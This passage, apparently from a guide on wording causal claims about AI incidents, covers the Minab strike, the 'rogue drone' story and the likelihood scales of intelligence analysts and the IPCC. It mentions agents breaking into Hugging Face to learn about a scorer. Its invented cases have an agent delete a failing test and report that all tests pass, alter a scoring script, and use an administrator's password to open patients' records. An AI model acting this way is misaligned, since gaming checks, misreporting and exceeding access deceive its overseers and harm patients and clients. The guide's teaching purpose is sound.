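| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | None |
| Apple | An internal update | None |
| NSA | A security patch | Indirect: AI had helped find the flaws |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. They had an interest in calming people, but nobody produced evidence that contradicted their statements. Findlay Whitelaw of the security company Exabeam pointed out in TechRadar's *Plan for more disruption, not less* (2026) that timing alone doesn't establish a common cause.

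A simple calculation supports her. Suppose unrelated major outages happen at random, averaging one a week. The chance of five or more in a given week is about 0.4%, but over 13 years (676 weeks) we would expect two or three such weeks. So even the week that one researcher quoted by TechRadar described as the worst in 13 years could be due to chance.

The same calculation doesn't rule out a general increase in outages. If more urgent patches had doubled the average rate to two a week, a week with at least five would be about 14 times as likely. Microsoft's November security release fixed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier, so an increase in outages is plausible. But a higher rate wouldn't show which outages the patches had caused.

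AI played a part in the NSA outage, if Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is right about the cause. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that powers many websites, and organisations were rushing to fix them. Clayton said this patching had stopped some systems, including the NSA's, from coming back up. The NSA itself mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". Even if Clayton is right, "AI took down the NSA's network" would be misleading, because nobody has reported that an AI system changed anything on it.

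The Week also quotes a Washington Sun report that experts blamed most of the failures on attempts to fix flaws found by AI. Of the five causes stated in the table, only the NSA's clearly fits that explanation. Microsoft's might fit too, because the company didn't tell the Associated Press what its network fix was for. Its statement that the outage didn't come from "AI / agents" would still be true if AI had found the problem being fixed.

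Observer's columnist, who works with technology executives, handled this uncertainty well. He first wrote that he had no inside knowledge and couldn't say for certain what had caused any of the outages. He then gave his view that overworked technical teams had played a part in some of them.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military was using Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir, to help choose and organise its targets. Maven used AI models including Anthropic's Claude.

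Within two weeks, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data might have led to the strike. Members of Congress asked whether AI had picked the target. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) then concluded that the speculation about AI had been wrong, although he noted that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a computer check of the satellite images. He relied on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, and much of his account described how the US usually selects targets.

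The answer soon looked better supported than it was. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) quoted the director of a Ukrainian drone company, who thought AI wasn't the main problem but had no inside knowledge of the strike. It then presented Albergotti's sources as having "confirmed" that assessment. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* called AI's role "unclear".

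In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation described a chain of failures to Bloomberg, whose story the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They said the site had once been part of a military compound and the targeting database still listed it as one. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. Commanders were in a hurry, and cuts had reduced the regional command's civilian protection team from ten people to one. Some staff also relied too heavily on Maven, according to the officials, and expected it to flag outdated information.

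| Speaker | What they were placed to know | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|
| Officials in the investigation | Its evidence and draft findings | Hard to judge, because they are unnamed |
| Palantir | How Maven works and what the contract covers | Sells Maven |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Little about this strike | Sells Claude and is in a legal dispute with the government |

Palantir said it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This doesn't contradict the officials, since Maven may have worked as designed while its users expected more of it. In *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*, Manson and Chang report that Amodei told Bloomberg he didn't know what role Claude had played. He also said he thought a human had made the final decision. Since he had no access to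 the military's records, a writer should report this as his belief.

"Humans, not AI" therefore claims too much. So does IBTimes UK's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had published no findings, and the article's summary lists reliance on AI as one of three contributing factors. As The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out, the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school.

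The database error is the best-supported cause, because Albergotti's experts said that a site identified as a school would have come off the target list. Maven's contribution is harder to estimate, because reviewers working more slowly without it might have caught the error or might have trusted the same database. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. Investigators could run it on the February file for Minab. If it flagged the school, and if someone would have acted on the warning, the lack of such a check was probably a contributing factor. That result wouldn't show that Palantir had broken its contract.

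O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings on November 26, and mentions multiple media reports that cite US officials. Several reports can rest on the same few people, so a writer should count original sources rather than articles. The New Indian Express, for example, relied largely on Bloomberg.

### The drone that never killed anyone

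In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing, told a London conference about a drone trained "in simulation" to destroy missile sites. He said the drone earned points for each site it destroyed, so when its operator told it to hold fire, it killed the operator. When the trainers taught it not to kill the operator, he said, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using to stop it.

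The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, included the story in its online summary. On June 1 Vice published an article about a drone that "goes rogue". According to Channel 4, the article got tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours. Insider and Fox News ran similar headlines.

A day later, Hamilton said he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force denied running any such simulation.

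It was reasonable to take the claim seriously because it came from a named official speaking on the record about his own field. But the early headlines reported a test for which nobody had produced a date, a location or a log. Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI, told DefenseScoop that his first reaction was to ask what had actually happened (*What the Pentagon can learn from the saga*).

The correction reached some of the audience. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* has a new headline and an explanation at the top, although its web address still contains the old claim. Reuters' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023) found that other people kept sharing the original story after the clarification. The Serbian broadcaster RTS reported the simulation as fact on June 2. Nearly three weeks later, SeeCheck's *Did an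 American AI drone kill the operator?* (2023) found that many media outlets in the Balkans had not passed on the correction.

Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force's 'rogue' AI* argues that the correction went "largely ignored". That may be right, but the evidence for it is a set of examples, not a count of how many people saw each version.

In the correction, Hamilton also claimed that the Air Force didn't need to run the experiment to know that the outcome was plausible. But Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop that he didn't think it could have happened as described. A writer who replaced "a drone killed its operator" with "experts know that a drone would do this" would still be reporting an untested claim.

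### Updates and corrections

An update adds information that wasn't available before, while a correction tells readers that something in the article was wrong. If a writer had accurately reported in March that AI's role at Minab was unclear, the article would need an update after the September accounts. If the article had said that AI played no part, it would need a correction, because even in March the evidence didn't support that claim.

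A useful correction repeats the error, gives the right information and has a date. For the drone story, it could have been:

"Correction, June 2, 2023: We reported that an AI-controlled drone killed its operator in a US Air Force simulation. The Air Force says it never ran such a simulation, and Colonel Hamilton says he was describing a thought experiment. We have changed the headline."

Anthropic added a note dated August 3 to its July report, saying it had corrected the name of the test in OpenAI's incident. The note doesn't give the wrong name, so someone who had copied the name into another article couldn't tell from the note alone whether they had to fix it.

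The correction should also appear where people will see the claim. Willison (2023) had quoted the drone story on his blog and put his update directly below the quoted passage. For a news article, the headline, summary and social media preview may all need changing, since many people see nothing else. The outlet should also post the correction from any account it used to promote the story and tell any partners that republished the article.

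Disputed accounts need a date in the text itself, along with the event that would prompt a revision. An account of the Minab strike could read: "As of November 26, 2026, the Pentagon had not published its findings. Officials involved in the investigation say that outdated intelligence and too much reliance on an AI system contributed to the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. We will revise this account when the Pentagon releases its report." The writer has to keep a list of such promises, because the report may come out months later, when the story is no longer in the news.

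## How should confidence in a causal claim be put into words?

A writer who means 60% by "probably" can mislead readers who take it to mean 90%, even if the account is sourced and dated. Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and medical researchers all have rules for expressing confidence, and much of what they do would work in a report on an AI system. Psychologists have also tested how readers understand such wording.

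### Three systems in use

US intelligence analysts who express a probability in words must use a fixed set of terms, each with a range of percentages. This rule comes from a directive called ICD 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published as *Analytic Standards* (2015) and has since amended. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines a similar set for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research.

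| ICD 203 | Range | IPCC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

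An 85% chance is "very likely" on the intelligence scale but "likely" on the climate scale. A 60% chance is "likely" on the intelligence scale but "about as likely as not" on the climate scale. An AI report could use either scale, but it has to say which.

Under ICD 203, analysts must also distinguish information from assumptions and judgements. If a judgement depends on an assumption, they should explain what happens to it if the assumption is wrong. METR's findings on the Hugging Face attack could be set out like this:

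- *Information:* an AI analyst found an interest in the scorer in the written reasoning of 97 out of 100 agents.
- *Assumption:* the reasons the agents wrote down were the ones that moved them.
- *Judgement:* most of these agents joined the attack at least partly to learn about the scorer.

Without the assumption, the 97 describes what the agents wrote and leaves open why they attacked.

The IPCC rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. It uses these ratings to derive a level of confidence, from very low to very high, and explains its reasoning in a "traceable account". If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, it reports those two ratings and gives no confidence level. This approach would suit the disputed Amazon outage of December 2025. The IPCC also asks for separate ratings for a cause and for an effect that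 depends on it. A report on the outage could then treat it as certain that the service went down and still rate the cause as "limited evidence, low agreement".

Medical reviewers use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials usually start with a higher rating than other studies, according to *Assessing causality in epidemiology*. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) lists five reasons for reviewers to then lower the rating: risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision and publication bias (when unwelcome results stay unpublished).

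Santesso, Glenton and colleagues' *GRADE guidelines 26* (2019) bases the wording of a claim on the certainty of the evidence. A treatment with a large effect "results in a large reduction" if certainty is high, "likely results in" one if it is moderate, and "may result in" one if it is low. The team tested its wording in workshops and in a survey of 110 people, mostly specialists in reviews. Half of the respondents rejected "appears" for low-certainty evidence, and some said it sounded supernatural. Nearly everyone (84 of 85) agreed that a statement should convey both the size of an effect and its certainty.

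OpenAI's claim that its production prompt and harness can make break-ins more than 100 times rarer shows why both are needed. The effect is very large and comes from an experiment, so the rating could start at high. But OpenAI didn't report the number of runs (imprecision), and may have tested a different model from the one behind most of the attack (indirectness). Lowering the rating one level for each problem gives the wording "the production setup may result in a large reduction in break-ins". Another rater could lower it further, but would have to give a reason. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical reviews, advises stating the certainty wherever the result appears, including the abstract, so a company following it would also state the certainty in its blog post.

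### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable something is. Confidence is how good the basis for that probability is, and the two can come apart completely.

Suppose an agent deletes a file in 1,000 of 2,000 test runs. The likelihood that it will delete the file in the next run is about 50%, with high confidence. A colleague asked about a second, untested agent also answers 50%, because she has no idea. Each agent is then run once and deletes the file. The estimate for the first agent rises from 50% to 50.02%. If the colleague initially considered every deletion rate equally plausible, her estimate for the second rises to about 67%.

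The IPCC's guidance does not allow "about as likely as not" to be used for a lack of knowledge. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. In the invented case of the agent that emailed a confidential forecast to a client, the final probabilities were 0.52 for disregard of the rule and 0.46 for an unclear instruction. An analyst could write: "There is a roughly even chance (45–55%) that the agent knowingly broke the rule. We have low confidence in this estimate because it depends on our own guesses about how such agents behave."

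The directive never defined the confidence levels, and agencies use them inconsistently, according to the National Intelligence University. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that the numbers behind the IPCC's likelihood terms come from different kinds of statistics, so no single standard interpretation of probability fits them all. An AI report can avoid both problems by stating where each number came from, such as "based on 2,000 reruns" or "the average of three investigators' estimates".

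### What readers make of the words

Readers draw fewer distinctions between causal phrases than writers do. *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017) describes four experiments in which people judged how strongly a headline claimed that one thing caused another. *How much are readers misled by headlines* (Fradera, 2017) reports that in the first experiment, 71 people gave headlines such as "Being breastfed makes children behave better" a score of 75 or more out of 100. "Is linked to" and "is associated with" both scored about 50, although only the first hints at a cause. In later experiments, readers took "can" as a fairly strong claim, but they treated "may", "might" and "could" as interchangeable and rated them no higher than a plain correlation.

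Readers therefore sorted causal claims into three categories: "makes", "can make", and everything weaker. Replacing "might cause" with "is associated with" changes very little for them.

Correlational wording can also suggest a cause. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, used invented words so that participants couldn't rely on background knowledge. When told that one thing "is associated with" a higher risk of another, 87% chose "the first causes the second" over the reverse. Most people still preferred that reading in a further study that also offered a third factor as the explanation. When the wording was "is associated with" and didn't mention risk, 47% still chose a causal answer. If nobody has tested whether a link is causal, the report should state that in a separate sentence, because "associated" won't convey it.

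Readers can also misinterpret probability words. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 responses, in which people read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities they were meant to convey. In every sample, the estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so people took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than it should and "very unlikely" a higher one. In an experiment by Budescu's group, printing the numerical range next to the term raised the share of answers that matched the IPCC guidelines from 27% to 40%.

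*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger improvement with the ICD 203 terms, perhaps because no two terms have overlapping ranges. The study randomly assigned 924 people to four formats and measured how much each reader's range for a term overlapped with the official one. The overlap averaged 32% with words alone and 66% with the numbers in brackets after the word. A link to a table of definitions, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, made little difference, so a glossary at the back of an incident report probably won't help much either.

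Some writers fear that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, people read a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK, by itself, with a numerical range, or with a sentence saying it could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the figure was 4.52 by itself, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Across all four experiments, the range reduced trust slightly and the vague sentence reduced it several times as much. The word "estimated" had no effect on trust, but it also didn't lead readers to notice any uncertainty.

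The team then tested this on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Reporting unemployment as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" did not detectably reduce trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. A follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found that reactions vary between countries. This research concerns uncertainty about numbers, and readers may react differently to uncertainty about a cause.

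Cautious wording doesn't seem to reduce news coverage much either. In the 2019 randomised trial of press releases by Adams and colleagues, 55% of releases got coverage whether or not the researchers had suggested wording that matched the evidence. With the margin of error, the figure for releases with suggestions could be anywhere from about 46% to 61%, so a modest loss is possible. Explicit caveats, such as a statement that the study couldn't establish a cause, appeared in 20% of news stories when the press release contained one and in under 1% when it didn't. Releases with such caveats got more coverage (66% against 52%), but that comparison wasn't randomised, and better studies may be more likely to get both caveats and coverage.

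### A wording scale for AI reports

These results suggest choosing a phrase by the kind of evidence behind it, then putting the numbers in the same sentence. The scale below applies this to an invented case. A company asks a coding agent to fix its payment software and mentions a deadline in the prompt. The agent deletes a failing test and reports that all tests pass.

| Wording | Evidence needed | Sample sentence |
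|---|---|---|
| Occurred with | A record of both things | "The agent deleted a test during a task whose prompt mentioned a deadline." |
| Was more frequent when | Rates with and without the factor, from existing records | "In last year's logs, the agent deleted tests in 12 of 400 tasks with a deadline and 6 of 600 without. Nobody has checked whether the deadline was the reason." |
| Changed when we changed | Runs that differ only in that factor | "When we took the deadline out of the prompt, deletions fell from 300 to 60 per 1,000 runs." |
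| Was necessary in this case | The same, plus reasons to think the case resembles the runs | "Without the deadline, the agent probably (more than 70% likely) would not have deleted the test." |
| Acted in order to | A defined goal, predictions that came true in new situations, and tests of rival explanations | "The agent deleted the test in order to get a passing result: when we locked the file, it altered the scoring script instead, and when we told it the test didn't count, it left both alone." |

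The logs in the second row can't establish a cause, because tasks with deadlines may also be harder. The formula for the probability of necessity gives (0.30 − 0.06)/0.30 = 0.80, and the fourth row uses "more than 70%" to allow for chance.

A claim about a mechanism inside the model needs the third kind of evidence, applied to the model's internals, as in "When we suppressed this pattern of activity, deletions fell by half."

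The rows are ordered by how much evidence they need, not by how serious the event was. If an agent wipes a hospital's records, the evidence about the cause may never support more than the wording in the first row. Nobody has tested this scale on readers, and the experiments on headlines suggest that the phrases alone wouldn't be enough. Readers can judge the strength of a claim mostly from the numbers and from a plain statement that something is untested.

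### "Tried" and "wanted"

Most people would write "tried" or "wanted" rather than "acted in order to", but some would ban both verbs for AI systems. Readers are used to these verbs describing people, so "wanted" suggests feelings and lasting preferences that nobody has measured. Writers can nearly always use a plainer alternative, such as "disabled the shutdown script" for "wanted to survive". A ban is also easier for an editor to enforce than a rule to "use with care".

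But banning verbs like "tried" also removes information. If a writer replaces "the agent tried to log in" with "the agent entered four passwords", readers no longer learn what the four entries had in common or that a fifth was likely. Writers who avoid such verbs also tend to write phrases like "unauthorised access occurred", which hide that the agent did it.

The verbs are useful if the writer defines and tests them. "Tried to get a result" can mean that the agent took steps that would produce the result, switched to another route when one was blocked, and stopped once it had the result or no longer needed it. The writer can check each part, as in the last row of the scale, without taking a view on whether the agent has experiences. An agent that stopped at the first locked file would fail the test, and the report should then say only that it deleted the file.

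Saying that a model "wanted" something requires evidence of the same pattern across many different tasks, because most readers take the word to mean a preference that lasts beyond the task. A headline has no room to define the word, which is a good reason to keep it out of headlines even when the article can justify it.

### Rewriting an overclaim

Here is how a careless report might describe the deleted test:

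"Panicking over a deadline, an AI agent destroyed the safety checks on a company's payment software. Investigators have confirmed that pressure makes AI cheat. The agent then lied to cover its tracks. Its training had taught it to succeed at any cost."

Suppose the investigators know that the software had 212 tests, that the agent deleted one, and that the deadline had the effect shown in the scale. They haven't yet tested the agent's goal, and they had no access to its training.

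| Original | Rewrite | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Panicking over a deadline, an AI agent destroyed the safety checks on a company's payment software. | An AI agent deleted one of the 212 tests for a company's payment software after the test failed. | There is no evidence of panic, and "the safety checks" implies all of them. |
| Investigators have confirmed that pressure makes AI cheat. | When investigators reran the task, the agent deleted the test in 300 of 1,000 runs with a deadline in the prompt and 60 of 1,000 without it. | They tested one agent, one task and one kind of pressure. |
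| The agent then lied to cover its tracks. | It then reported that all tests had passed and did not mention the deletion. | The report was misleading, but "lied" is a claim about intent. |
| Its training had taught it to succeed at any cost. | The investigators did not examine the agent's training, so they can't say whether it played a part. | This was a guess. |

The careless version also left out the best evidence, that removing one sentence from the prompt cut deletions by 80%. That finding is more useful to other companies than panic, because they can check their own prompts.

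### When caution hides the finding

A common objection to careful wording is that a frightened company can use "may" and "potentially" to hide a serious failure. The reader experiments partly support this objection. People interpret "very likely" as closer to 50% than the writer intends, and they rate a claim with "may" as no stronger than a claim of correlation, so a few hedges in a row can make a solid result seem poorly supported.

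Consider another invented case. In a test at a clinic, an agent's instructions forbid it to use any account but its own. In 41 of 50 runs it uses an administrator's password that it found in a file, and in 38 it opens patients' records. The company writes:

"Under certain conditions, the agent may in some instances have exhibited behaviour potentially inconsistent with access expectations. Further research is needed to understand the underlying causes."

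This is underclaiming. The company doesn't know why the agent did it, and it has spread that uncertainty over everything else, including what the logs plainly show. A better version would be:

"The agent broke an explicit access rule in 41 of 50 runs and opened patients' records in 38 of them. Clinics should not use it on systems that hold patients' records until we have fixed this. We don't yet know whether it misunderstood the rule or disregarded it."

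The wording now expresses uncertainty only about the cause. With 50 runs, the true rate could be between about 69% and 90%. A longer report should include that range, but the agent would be unsafe for a clinic at any rate within it.

The official systems allow firm wording. Mastrandrea and colleagues let IPCC authors state a finding as plain fact when the evidence is overwhelming. They also reserve low-confidence findings for areas of major concern and ask for the reasons, so a report can include a weakly supported explanation if a lot depends on it. Under ODNI's standards, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong.

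A causal claim can also be too weak. If an experiment found 300 deletions when a deadline was mentioned and 60 when it wasn't, "The deadline may be linked to the deletions" would be a poor summary, because readers would think the experiment found only a correlation. "Mentioning a deadline made this agent delete the test more often" is accurate and states the cause directly. Adams and colleagues recommend direct causal language for most experimental results.

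### Scoring past claims

Writers can check how reliable their "probably" is by recording each causal claim with its exact wording, the date, a probability and the finding that would settle whether it is true. Attaching percentages to judgements is an old practice. According to the CIA, the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with it in two of its main publications in January 1976.

When a later investigation settles a claim, the writer can calculate its Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. A claim stated with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it turns out true and 0.81 if it turns out false.

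| Probability given to each claim | Average score |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.196 |
| 80% | 0.160 |
| 50% | 0.250 |

The score penalises both overclaiming and underclaiming, and here the writer who answered 50% every time does worst. But ten claims are too few to judge a writer by. Even a writer whose 80% claims are right 80% of the time in the long run would get six or fewer right out of ten about 12% of the time.

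Causal claims are harder to score than weather forecasts because often nobody establishes the cause. The writer can instead choose a test in advance and score the claim by its result. For "the deadline probably caused the deletion", the test could be whether removing the deadline at least halves the deletion rate in reruns. Claims that nobody settles should stay on the list, marked as unsettled, and the writer should report how many there are. Otherwise the score will reflect only the claims that somebody checked, which are likely to be the most dramatic ones. When a judgement changes, ODNI's standards require analysts to explain which new information or reasoning changed it. A published correction to an AI report could do the same.

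Some claims are too vague to be scored as right or wrong. OpenAI's July statement that its models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" is one, because almost any kind of cheating would fit it. If OpenAI had written that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to copy the answers, METR's August report would have been evidence against that claim.
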